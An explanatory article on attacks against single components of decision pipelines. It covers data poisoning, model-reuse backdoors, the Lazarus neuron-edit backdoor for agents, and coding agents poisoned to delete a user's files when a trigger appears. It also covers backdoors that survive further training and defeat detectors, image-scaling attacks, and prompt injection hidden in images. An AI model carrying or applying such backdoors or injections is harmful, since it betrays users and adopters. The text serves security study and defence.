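# Attacks on single components of automated decision systems

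## What is a decision pipeline, and how can one part of it be attacked?

A decision pipeline is a chain of parts that turns raw data into a decision, with each part using the output of earlier ones. Lenders use pipelines to approve or refuse loans, social media companies use them to take down posts, and carmakers use them to decide when a vehicle should brake. Each part is called a component, and engineers can build, replace or test it separately. The parts before a component are upstream of it, and the parts after it are downstream. Different firms often supply different components. A bank may buy income records from one company and a fraud model from another, then write the approval rule itself.

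An attacker may be able to get the decision they want by making one component give a wrong output, even if all the other components work as designed. The decision may also stay the same, because later components sometimes correct or ignore an error. Security researchers have studied attacks on machine learning since at least 2006, but according to the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*, most papers in the field analyse a specific model under laboratory conditions, and few deal with the system around it.

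### The pipeline as a composition of functions

A decision pipeline can be written as decision = h(g(f(x))), where x is the raw data, f collects and prepares it, g is a model that turns the prepared data into a score, and h turns the score into an action.

Real systems usually have more steps than this. A data feed brings in records or sensor readings, and a preparation step cleans, resizes or converts them. A feature extractor, which is itself a model, turns a raw input such as an image into numbers that a later model classifies. A scorer combines the model's predictions into one figure, a threshold step compares that figure with a cut-off, and the system acts on the result, for example by transferring money, removing a post or braking. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) counts nine components in a generic system because it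 includes the steps that produce the model, such as assembling a dataset and running the learning algorithm. Those steps matter for security because an attacker who cannot alter g directly may still influence it through its training data.

Many current systems have branches and loops. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) describes such a pipeline of language models as a graph of functions. Each function takes the outputs of the components directly before it and returns a probability distribution over possible outputs, since a language model can answer the same input in different ways. *SETA* (2026) adds routing functions, which use a component's output to select the components that run next. A wrong output can therefore change which components run next and what inputs they receive. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) gives a hypothetical case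 in which an employee tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A classifier labels the message a mental health crisis, the label triggers an intervention plan, and the episode ends with a formal report on file.

### Where an attacker can act

The attack surface of a system is the set of all points at which an attacker can influence it. In an early account that still holds up, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, treated the attack surface as a data-processing pipeline at a time when most work looked at learning algorithms in isolation. In the pipeline's four stages, the system collects inputs from sensors or databases, processes them digitally, runs the model, and passes the output to a person or another system that acts on it. In a car, a camera records a scene, software turns it into pixels, a model labels the pixels as a stop sign, and the car stops.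 An attacker can interfere with data collection or processing, corrupt the model, or tamper with its output. If a later rule acts only above a set level of confidence, an attacker can also prevent the action by lowering the model's confidence below that level, even if the model's answer is still correct.

Some of these points lie on a trust boundary, where data or software passes from one party's control into another's. An applicant's uploaded payslip crosses one, and so does a model that a bank downloads from a vendor.

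What an attacker needs depends on whether they alter a component, feed it false input, or exploit its normal behaviour.

Altering a component means replacing g with another function g′, so that the system computes h(g′(f(x))) on honest data. The attacker needs write access to the component or to whatever produces it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists control of a model's parameters, source code and training data as separate capabilities. To change a cut-off in a settings file, an attacker needs to know little more than where the file is. Steering a model through its training data is harder, and the attacks of this type that Papernot and colleagues surveyed needed some knowledge of how the model learns.

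Poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from or looks up. The attacker may need little access. On a site that turns user reports into training labels, for example, anyone with an account can report harmless images as violent. Papernot and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kearns, give a theoretical limit on how much poisoning a learner can tolerate. To keep the error rate at ε, the share β of training data that the attacker controls must satisfy β ≤ ε/(1 + ε), whatever the learning algorithm. For an error rate of 10%, that is about 9% of the data. The bound assumes a worst-case attacker, and a less skilled one would do less damage with the same share.

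A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. The model performs normally on all other inputs, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks on predictive models in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, although an attacker who controls the training code can also plant one.

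In a false-input attack, every component stays as it was and the system computes h(g(f(x′))), where x′ misstates the world, as a forged payslip or a fake sensor reading does. The attacker needs control of some source that the pipeline reads, but not access to the pipeline itself. The attacker needs little knowledge when the direction of the effect is obvious, as when a higher income makes a loan more likely, and more when the data goes through preparation steps before it reaches the model. Papernot and colleagues distinguish attackers who can set a model's input directly from those who reach it "through pipeline only", whose changes must survive every step on the way.

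An attacker can exploit a component's normal behaviour by supplying an input that it handles badly, without altering the component or making a false statement. This often takes no more access than an ordinary user has; the harder requirement is knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker knows the model in full, a black-box attacker knows little and may only be able to send inputs and observe outputs, and gray-box attackers fall in between. The most familiar case is the adversarial example, an input with a change δ that people barely notice, chosen so that g(z + δ) = o, where z is the model's usual input and o is the output the attacker wants. In one white-box experiment from before 2016, a handwritten-digit model with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of such inputs. A picture altered in this way still shows what it showed before, so it belongs in this category rather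 than with false inputs such as the forged payslip.

Prompt injection is text placed in a language model's input that the model treats as an instruction. It too exploits normal behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives its developer's instructions and outside data through the same channel. Anyone who can edit a document the model will read can therefore try to give it instructions.

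How an attack is classified depends partly on which component is being considered. Someone who breaks into an income-data supplier's database and changes the records has altered the data feed, but the scorer downstream is intact and receives false input.

### An invented loan

The following lender and all its numbers are invented. The lender computes

score = 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt share,

with yearly income in thousands and the debt share as the percentage of income that goes to repaying debts. It approves applicants who score 600 or more. One applicant has an income of 40 and a debt share of 20.

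| Case | Income | Debt share | Score | Cut-off | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest data | 40 | 20 | 520 | 600 | Refusal |
| Falsified debt feed | 40 | 0 | 580 | 600 | Refusal |
| Falsified income feed | 90 | 20 | 620 | 600 | Approval |
| Lowered threshold | 40 | 20 | 520 | 520 | Approval |

Later components can absorb an error (remove it), propagate it (pass it on) or amplify it (enlarge it). The scorer passes the false debt figure on as 60 extra points, and the threshold absorbs them because scores of 520 and 580 both lead to refusal. The applicant is 80 points short, and falsifying the debt feed alone cannot close that gap as long as the preparation step rejects negative debts. An income of 80 or more would close it.

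Whether the error is absorbed depends on the applicant as well as the pipeline. Someone with an income of 55 and the same debt share scores 550, and the same false debt figure raises that score to 610, which is enough for approval. An absorbed error can still do harm, because with the debt share already at 0, the first applicant needs a falsified income of only 50 to reach 600, which is far more believable than 80.

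Lowering the threshold to 520 also gets the applicant approved, but it approves everyone else who scores between 520 and 599, so the lender's approval rate rises and someone may ask why. The false income changes only one file, so an attacker who wants a single decision has a reason to prefer the feed, even if the threshold is easier to access.

The same applicant could also exploit the feed's normal behaviour. Suppose the feed estimates yearly income by multiplying the latest month's pay by twelve, and the applicant persuades an employer to pay several months' wages at once, 7,500 in all. The payment is real and the feed works as built, but the scorer still receives an income figure of 90 (in thousands).

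### Measuring what happens to an error

Nilayam and Nayak turn absorption and amplification into a quantity. For two connected components i and j, they change the output of i, measure how far the output of j moves, and average the ratio:

σ = E[change in j's output / change in i's output].

The connection is an amplifier if σ is above 1 and an absorber if σ is below 1. The factors multiply along a path, so an error that doubles at one connection and shrinks to 0.34 of its size at the next ends at 0.68 of its original size.

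The average can mislead because, as the loan example shows, a change of 60 points may have no effect near a threshold while a change of 80 changes the outcome. Nilayam and Nayak found a similar split in a company's conversational system built from language models. On the connections with an average just above 1, between 52% and 65% of the changes shrank, while 12% to 23% grew by more than half, some of them about sevenfold. They therefore also define a bifurcation threshold, the smallest change in a component's output that sends the system down a different route. The nearest equivalent for the first loan applicant is 80 points. Their data came from ordinary variation and deliberate test changes, not from an attacker, who would look for the minority of changes that grow.

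An error's effect can also fade over time. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models a self-driving car in which an upstream error at time s raises the rate of downstream errors at time t by α × exp(−β(t − s)). The increase starts at α and fades at a speed set by β, because the car keeps receiving new data that corrects or overrides the old. This fading is an assumption of the model, and it suits accidental errors better than attacks. The effects of separate errors add up, so an attacker who can repeat the false signal can keep the rate of downstream errors high.

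### Does division into parts help the attacker or the defender?

Both sides have plausible arguments about how real systems behave. The direct way to check them is an end-to-end test, in which researchers attack one component and measure the final decision.

The first argument on the attacker's side is that later components treat earlier output as true. The lender's scorer has no second source for income, so it computes with whatever number it receives. Something similar happens among agents, which are language models that use tools and take actions over several steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and the downstream agents corrected only a small fraction of upstream errors, even though one of them was the critic. These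 errors were ordinary mistakes. An attacker who picks a believable error would probably do at least as well, but Barrak's result does not establish that.

Using separate suppliers may increase the risk. According to Neumann and Singh, each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages, and usually nobody can observe all of them together. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US regulators, acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology behind a product it buys from a vendor. Suppliers also sell the same component to many customers, so one compromised model could reach all of them.

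Teams often test each part alone, on inputs that may differ from those it receives in use. Some parts may also get less scrutiny than others. The Federal Reserve guidance does not count deterministic rules as models unless some statistical, economic or financial theory underlies them, so a simple cut-off could fall outside the checks that apply to the model feeding it. The guidance does recommend considering aggregate risk, including how models depend on one another and on common data.

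Handoffs between components also help defenders, because an engineer can place a check at each one. *AgentAsk* (2025) compares a corrupted intermediate result to a subtle formula error in a spreadsheet that spoils every chart made from it, and proposes that the receiving agent ask for verification at the handoff, before the error spreads. In the loan example, a check could compare the income figure with tax records. A single large model that went straight from documents to a decision would have no handoff where an engineer could add such a check.

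Having separate parts also makes it possible to search a system methodically for weaknesses. *Security and Privacy* recommends drawing the whole system, marking its trust boundaries and checking every component and connection against a list of threats. One common checklist has six categories, including tampering and false identity. Applying it to seven components in a row and the six connections between them produces 78 questions, a manageable number for a security team. When something goes wrong, a record of what each component received and returned can help identify the faulty one. *SETA* automates this by comparing how components behave on an input and on altered versions of it, although a narrow or biased choice of alterations can lead it to identify the wrong component. The owner can then isolate or replace the faulty component and leave the rest running.

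All of this assumes that the parts can be analyzed separately, and Neumann and Singh doubt that they always can. They use the comparison of a blended soup, in which nobody can pick out the ingredient that tastes wrong and the fault may lie in the combination. Components that call each other repeatedly, or that run only under certain conditions, can produce effects that none of them produces alone. The lender's formula is easier to analyze because anyone can read off what each input contributed. This is much harder with a chain of language models that rewrite one another's text, so the defender's argument is weaker in that case.

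## Can a borrowed model carry an attack into someone else's system?

Developers often download someone else's trained feature extractor, attach their own classifier and train the whole system further on their own data. This takes much less work than starting from nothing, because an extractor trained on everyday photographs also picks out useful patterns in medical images. However, a large part of the pipeline then comes from outside the developer's trust boundary. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) searched 16,167 machine-learning projects that were active on GitHub in 2016 and found that 2,220 of them, almost 14%, used at least one of five popular image models.

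An attacker can publish a slightly altered copy of a popular extractor, which a developer may use to build a system or install later as an update. After that, the attacker has no access. They do not know which classifier the developer will attach, or how and on what data the developer will train the system further (called tuning), and they cannot change the inputs that the finished system receives. Ji and colleagues asked whether such an attacker could still decide the system's answer for one chosen input, such as a skin image of a particular patient. They called this a model-reuse attack. It creates a backdoor whose trigger, the input that sets it off, is an ordinary picture with no added mark.

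### How the attack works

The system computes c(e(x)) for an input x, where e is the extractor, whose output numbers are called features, and c is the classifier. The attacker wants an altered extractor e′ that makes the system misclassify a target input t but leaves its other answers unchanged. They have the original extractor, the target, and one reference input r from the class they want the system to assign to t. To pass as another person in a face recognition system, for example, they need a photo of themselves and one of that person.

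The attacker first makes variants of t and r by keeping the parts of each picture that matter most for its class and replacing the rest with random noise. Using these variants makes the attack more likely to work on a slightly blurred or noisy copy of the target.

The attacker then uses the variants to find the features that decide the class. All variants of one picture belong to the same class, so a feature that is large and hardly changes between variants is probably important. Ji and colleagues score feature i as

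s_i = μ_i / σ_i,

where μ_i is the feature's mean across the variants and σ_i its standard deviation, and they keep the features with the largest scores in absolute value. Different inputs tended to have different important features, which helps an attacker who wants to change the class of one without disturbing many others.

Finally, the attacker changes a small set of parameters in e so that the important features of t move toward those of r. They use gradients, which developers also use in ordinary training, to calculate how much each parameter affects each feature. They pick parameters that strongly affect t but only weakly affect r. They want to leave all other inputs alone, but r is the only other example they have, so they use it as a proxy for the rest. They repeat the process, finding the important features and changing parameters, until the features of t stop changing.

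### Results in four systems

Ji and colleagues tried the attack on systems for skin cancer screening, spoken digit recognition, face verification and steering. For each of the first three, they attacked 100 target inputs and measured the result after tuning had changed both the extractor and the classifier. The table gives the results for the settings that worked best overall.

| System | Accuracy with the genuine extractor | Targets misclassified as planned | Average confidence in the wrong class | Accuracy change on the extractor's original task | Accuracy change in the adopting system |
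|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 77.2% | 98% | 0.865 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Speech recognition | 82.2% | 96% | 0.943 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Face verification | 90.2% | 97% | 0.903 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline figure for speech is a change of less than 0.2% on other inputs, measured on the extractor's original task. In the adopting system the difference was up to 0.6%, or about six of the roughly 940 test recordings. A developer would probably not notice this, because training the same network twice can produce a difference of that size and the developer has no clean version to compare with.

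Tuning did not remove the backdoor. In the skin cancer system, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 96% however long the tuning went on. Tuning did tend to erase changes in the layers nearest the extractor's output, so the location of the altered parameters mattered.

The attack also worked with classifiers that the attacker had not planned for. When the researchers replaced the skin cancer classifier with three other designs, the success rates were 99%, 94% and 80%. Of the altered extractors, 73% worked with every design, compared with 78% for speech. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of most classifiers, which often have a single layer and shift their output roughly in proportion to a shift in the features. A more complicated classifier might be less affected, but it would need more training data, and people often borrow an extractor because they lack data.

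The steering system combined three extractors, one per camera, to predict the angle of the steering wheel. Its mean squared error was 0.018 with genuine extractors. In one set of tests, the attacker knew all three images of the target scene and altered one to three of the extractors.

| Altered extractors | Squared error on the target scene | Change in mean squared error on other scenes |
|---|---|---|
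| One | 0.25 | 0.0094 |
| Two | 0.31 | 0.0083 |
| Three | 0.67 | 0.0074 |

One altered extractor raised the error on the target scene to about 14 times the usual level, even with two genuine extractors running beside it. The comparison between rows is rough because the mix of network types also changed. The attack was also easier to notice here than in the other systems, because a change of 0.0094 is about half of the normal error. A developer with a clean version for comparison would almost certainly notice it.

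These experiments have two limits as evidence about real use. First, the researchers tested the attack's tolerance on noisy variants made by the same procedure the attacker used. A new photograph of the same mole, from another angle and in different light, might have quite different features. Second, the researchers measured nothing beyond the model's output. A doctor might order a biopsy even if the model labels a mole harmless, and a car may have other checks on its steering, so later parts of a real pipeline could correct some of these errors.

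### The forerunner of 2017

Three of the same researchers had already described a similar attack in *Modular Learning Component Attacks* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2017). They called the hidden behaviour a logic bomb, the software term for malicious code that stays inactive until a set condition occurs. Their attacker needed some of the developer's training data, as much as half of it in the standard image experiment. The 2018 version needed only a single reference input.

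One of their two targets was a system that predicts a patient's next diagnosis from a list of earlier tests, prescriptions and diagnoses. Its extractor is a table M that holds 100 numbers for each of 2,761 medical events, and a patient's features are a weighted average of the entries for their events. The attacker adds a change E, giving M′ = M + E, and chooses E to minimize

‖M′(t − p)‖ − ‖M′(t − n)‖ + λ‖E‖,

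where t is the target patient, p the average patient in the class the attacker wants, and n the average patient in the correct class. The first two terms pull the target toward the wrong class and away from the right one, and the last keeps the change small. A further constraint, ‖Ex‖ ≤ δ, limits how far the features of any patient x known to the attacker may move. With changes to 20 of the 2,761 entries, the attack succeeded on 73% to 94% of targets, depending on the disease and the classifier, and altered the predictions for 0.4% to 1.3% of other patients.

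The other target was a skin cancer system much like the one of 2018. The paper is inconsistent about how much of the system's extractor the researchers changed. The abstract gives 3.3% of the parameters, and the introduction gives less than 3.3 per thousand (0.33%). The results table gives 0.34 per thousand (0.034%) for the setting that succeeded 99.9% of the time, which is about 8,000 of the 24 million parameters that Ji and colleagues list for the same network. The introduction's figure is correct as an upper limit but about ten times too high, and the abstract's is about a hundred times too high. The abstract's figure may come from a different result, since the diagnosis changed for 3.26% of the other patients.

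The success rate is less certain than the share of parameters, because the table gives 99.9% and the text gives 80% for what appears to be the same setting.

### Does high dimension explain it?

Both papers explain the attack by the size and complexity of modern networks. A network with millions of parameters can memorize its whole training set, so it should also be able to memorize one exception while the boundary between classes moves only near the target. Both cite the universal approximation theorem, according to which a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function. That theorem is about what some network could represent, so it doesn't establish that a small change to an already trained network can produce the exception.

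High dimension can help an attacker change a layer's output for one input with little effect on others. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the attacker replaces W with W + duᵀ, where u is the target input scaled to length 1 and d is the desired shift. The output for u moves by exactly d. For another input of length 1 at an angle θ to u, the output moves by d × cos θ. Between random directions in D dimensions, cos θ is typically about 1/√D in size, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. But real inputs are not random. Another patient's mole may produce an input in almost the same direction as the target, and the edit then changes the output for both.

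The experiments only partly support the argument. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of values per medical event from 50 to 200, the success rate rose by 3 to 27 percentage points in all twelve combinations of disease and classifier, and the attack affected fewer other patients. But the attack already succeeded on 48% to 91% of targets with 50 values, so high dimension made it easier but was not necessary. Ji and colleagues compared a full-size face network with versions that had lost a quarter and half of their filters. From the smallest network to the largest, the attack's success rate grew by 28% and the system's accuracy by 13.3%. Because the smaller networks were also worse at recognizing faces, this test cannot separate the effect of size from that of quality.

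### A backdoor in seven neurons

Many users now download language models as checkpoints, files that hold a model's trained parameters, or weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration from 2023. The company Mithril Security edited an open language model to produce one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to a public site and showed that its scores on standard tests stayed normal. The risk is greater with agents, because a computer may carry out an agent's output as a command.

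At Microsoft, Zeng and colleagues developed an attack called Lazarus that uses dormant neurons, which are neurons that hardly affect the model's answers when switched off. The attacker rewrites one dormant neuron for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a short command. When the trigger appears in text the agent is reading, these neurons fire in turn, and each makes its token the most likely next one. Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, discovered the underlying idea on its own in February 2026.

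In a model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers fitted only seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last block, using 23 recorded sessions. The model then predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it. A model with 27 billion parameters reached 51% with 23 sessions and 83.7% with 2,393. Its ordinary performance fell a little. It completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks instead of 41, and its single-attempt scores on two mathematics competitions fell by at most about four percentage points. The main tests replayed recorded sessions and supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step, so they are weaker evidence than attacks on a freely running agent would be.

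Zeng and colleagues also prove when so precise an edit is possible, which sharpens the argument about dimension. Let h be the model's internal state, a vector of D numbers. For each token of the command there must be a direction u and a margin ρ > 0 such that

- u · h ≥ ρ when that token is due, and
- u · h ≤ −ρ at every other position in the command and on every ordinary input that the proof covers.

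The states at the command's positions must also be linearly independent, and each token must be the model's top choice for some internal state. When all the conditions hold, the edited model produces the command, and its predictions on the covered inputs differ from the original's by at most √(κ/2) + ε on average. κ measures the effect of switching off the chosen neurons, and the attacker can make ε as small as they like. In two of the three models, κ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons off, so the first term was at most about 0.022, or about two percentage points of probability.

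A suitable direction always exists for up to D linearly independent states, but this guarantee does not extend to inputs outside the covered set. In ordinary use a model passes through far more than D states, so high dimension alone does not guarantee a suitable direction. The model's internal states must also already separate contexts with the trigger from those without it, which they often do. Simple linear classifiers needed only a few examples to detect triggers in the output of an agent's tools, but needed more for triggers in a user's request.

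### Poisoned training for coding agents

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tuning a model and publishing the result. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of its authors also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), an experimental study of such attacks. For this study, the researchers trained two small open models on about 2,400 solved programming tasks plus poisoned versions of some of them. In the poisoned versions, a trigger appears in the result of a tool call, and the model responds with a harmful action, such as deleting the user's files.

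The attack needed many poisoned examples. When they numbered 10% of the clean examples or fewer, the trigger never worked in unfamiliar code repositories. At 25% it worked in 33% to 63% of trials, and at 50% in 84% to 95%. On tasks like those in training, success was already at least 86% at the 25% level, so testing on familiar tasks would greatly overstate how well the attack transfers at that level. Syros and colleagues also added one clean counterpart for each poisoned example, to teach the model to act only on the trigger, so at the 50% level poisoned examples made up a quarter of the final training set. An attacker who publishes a whole model can easily arrange that, but one who can only slip examples into another developer's dataset would find it much harder, at least with this method.

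Like the 2018 attacker, this one does not know what system will adopt the model. An agent runs inside a harness, the program that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. The researchers built the poisoned examples with one harness, where the attack succeeded in 97% of trials for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The rates were 74% and 77% in a second harness, and 37% and 63% in a third, whose tools differed more from those of the first. The attack was less effective in the other harnesses, as it had been with some of the replacement classifiers.

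The backdoor also depended on the model's written reasoning. The poisoned examples included sentences mentioning the trigger before the model acted on it. Without these sentences, success in unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger. An owner who reads the agent's reasoning could therefore find signs of the backdoor, although larger models might learn it without such sentences.

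### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Developers who mix clean data of their own into a poisoned borrowed dataset can make the poison more effective, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model to answer only in German and had it generate 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the tuned copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

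Longer training does not explain the result. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, and twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all were poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues propose a simple regression model as the explanation. In an invented example, the strength of the unwanted trait is a + b, where a is the model's weight on the task (continuing a list) and b its weight on the trigger (the name). In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so training only requires a + b = 1. If training favours small weights and penalizes b more heavily, minimizing a² + 9b², the solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. An unrelated question that mentions Michael then brings out only a tenth of the trait. Adding clean examples that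 show the task without the name or the trait forces a toward 0 and b toward 1, which ties the trait to the name.

The effect also appeared outside number lists. In an image classifier, clean examples raised the share of marked digits that the model misread as a 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, they raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers when the trigger was present from 6.7% to 15.7%. Clean data was not always necessary, since one model learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened it. A developer who tests a borrowed dataset by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by adding clean data in the same format.

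### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Clarke and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned data in one training run, whereas an adopter who downloads a finished model trains it afterwards. This later training may not remove a backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that a range of safety training methods had failed to remove backdoors from language models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives this result as a reason to look for new defences.

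Syros and colleagues found the same with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for solving practice tasks. The poisoned tuning had lowered the models' scores on two programming benchmarks, and the researchers used a short period of this training to raise them again.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite score | SWE-bench Verified score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
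| Smaller | Poisoned | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| Smaller | After practice | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| Larger | Clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| Larger | Poisoned | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| Larger | After practice | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

Further training left the attack almost unchanged. It made the smaller model better than the clean one on one benchmark, which would give users a reason to choose it. The larger model recovered little of the performance it had lost, mainly because it often ran out of time. The attacker ran this training for only 12 to 22 steps and had no wish to remove the backdoor. A defender who trained for longer, or on data that happened to contain the trigger, might be more successful at removing the backdoor.

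Lazarus may be easier to remove because it changes only the last block of the network, and in 2018 tuning tended to erase changes near the output. A defender could also use a 2018 method, which deletes dormant neurons and then tunes the model. But Zeng and colleagues caution that deleting the neurons that a given rule selects may not remove the harmful command.

### Finding a backdoor in the weights

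Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors, so an early alternative was to disrupt the backdoor without finding it. Ji and colleagues added random noise to every parameter of the altered skin cancer extractor, but the largest amount they tried reduced the attack's success rate only to 88% and lowered accuracy by 7.5%.

Inspecting the weights has since become more practical. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify anomalous edits, and Zeng and colleagues measured how well. They gave two models 114 checkpoints edited with Lazarus and 103 clean ones, one at a time and without the original for comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, but it reached no decision on nearly all the rest of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged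 93% of the clean checkpoints to be clean, but it made the same judgment about 41% of the edited ones.

The researchers then built a detector from five measurements of the weights, such as whether one neuron has an unusually strong effect on the output. On a separate test set, it caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand on a public site had a backdoor, the detector would raise more than a hundred false alarms for each backdoor it caught. All the edited checkpoints came from the same attack on the same three models, so the detector's performance on other kinds of backdoor is unknown.

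Comparing the model with the original weights is more reliable. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus but recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it is said to come from. Lazarus changes a few groups of weights a lot, whereas legitimate tuning changes many weights a little. The adopter needs a trustworthy original, which signed provenance records can help establish, and must allow for harmless differences. Converting a model to another number format, for instance, can alter its parameters by as much as the attacks of 2017 and 2018 did. Comparison would probably help less against a model like the one Syros and colleagues made, because they planted the backdoor through tuning and the changes may look like those in any other tuned model.

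## Can the steps that prepare an input be used to attack?

Software usually prepares an image before it reaches a model, for example by cropping or shrinking it. Image classifiers typically accept only one size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and most photographs are much larger. An attacker can exploit the shrinking step by making a picture that shows something different once it is shrunk. A person who opens the file might see a sheep, while the model receives a picture of a wolf.

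The attacker only has to submit an image and doesn't alter any component. The model may even be right, since it did receive a picture of a wolf. Hiding the wolf is only useful when a person or another program checks the full-size picture first, because otherwise the attacker could submit an ordinary picture of a wolf.

### Why a few pixels decide the result

The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and drop the rest. Suppose a program shrinks a row of 12 pixels to 3 by keeping every fourth one. Each pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and an attacker blackens three of the 12.

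| Row of 12 pixels | Keeping every fourth pixel | Averaging each group of four |
|---|---|---|
| All at 200 | 200, 200, 200 | 200, 200, 200 |
| Pixels 4, 8 and 12 at 0, the rest at 200 | 0, 0, 0 | 150, 150, 150 |

In the middle column, three pixels determine the whole result. With averaging, changing the same three pixels only makes the result a quarter darker, and the attacker would have to blacken every pixel to get a black result. In two dimensions, the middle column's method shrinks 12 by 12 pixels to 3 by 3 using 9 of the 144 pixels, or 1 in 16. An attacker who controls those 9 pixels controls the small picture, and the rest can still show a sheep.

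Many common methods lie between these two. In 2020, Quiring, Klein and colleagues gave a general bound in *Adversarial Preprocessing*. If an image shrinks by the same ratio in both directions, the share r of its pixels that affect the result satisfies

r ≤ (σ/β)²,

where β is the shrinking ratio (4 in the example) and σ is the number of neighbouring pixels in each direction that the method combines into one. Keeping single pixels means σ = 1. Bilinear scaling, the default in the machine-learning frameworks they examined, often has σ = 2, so it uses at most a quarter of the pixels at a ratio of 4 and at most 4% at a ratio of 10. The attacker chooses the size of the image, so they can raise β and reduce the share of pixels they need to change.

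The attack relies on an effect called aliasing. When samples are too far apart to capture fine detail, very different signals can produce the same samples, and the attacker chooses a signal that looks harmless.

In general, the attacker starts with a source image S and a small target image T and looks for the smallest change Δ such that

‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The left side is the largest difference at any pixel between the shrunken picture and the target, and ε is a small tolerance. Common resizing methods amount to multiplying the image by two fixed matrices, one for height and one for width, so a computer can solve this as a standard optimization problem. The attacker needs to know the resizing method and the final size, but nothing about the model or its training data. Even a model that perfectly resisted adversarial examples would label the result a wolf.

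### Attacks on image classifiers

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing*. It worked on all the default resizing methods in the three machine-learning frameworks they tested. Resizing was also common in systems where a designer might expect to avoid it. Nvidia's sample self-driving models, for instance, took images of 200 by 66 pixels, a size that none of the company's recommended cameras produced.

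Commercial image-recognition services do not reveal how they resize uploads, but the researchers could work it out with 150 test images per service because few sizes and methods are in common use. They then hid the same picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs that contained no sheep. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most likely label for all 935. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. When the paper appeared, the three Chinese companies had confirmed the problem and were working on fixes.

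Xiao and colleagues also describe how people could misuse such images. An attacker could poison a public dataset with pictures that look correctly labelled to anyone who checks them. Web browsers shrink images too, so two people could open the same scanned contract at different sizes and read different terms. However, the attack needs a large difference between the two sizes, and a dark picture hidden in a white one leaves visible dots. Cropping or filtering the image before resizing can also spoil the attack, unless the attacker allows for that step.

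Quiring and colleagues showed altered images to 36 participants to test whether people notice the changes. With two of the three software libraries they studied, OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the shrinking ratio exceeded 5. The third library, Pillow, increases σ as the ratio grows in all but its simplest method. The attack still produced the wrong label in at least 87% of cases with Pillow, but it had to change so many pixels that participants always noticed the hidden picture.

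### Instructions hidden in images

Many language models can read text in images, so a hidden picture can carry a prompt injection. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this in August 2025 in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The attack worked on Gemini CLI (a command-line program for Google's Gemini models), Google's Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product.

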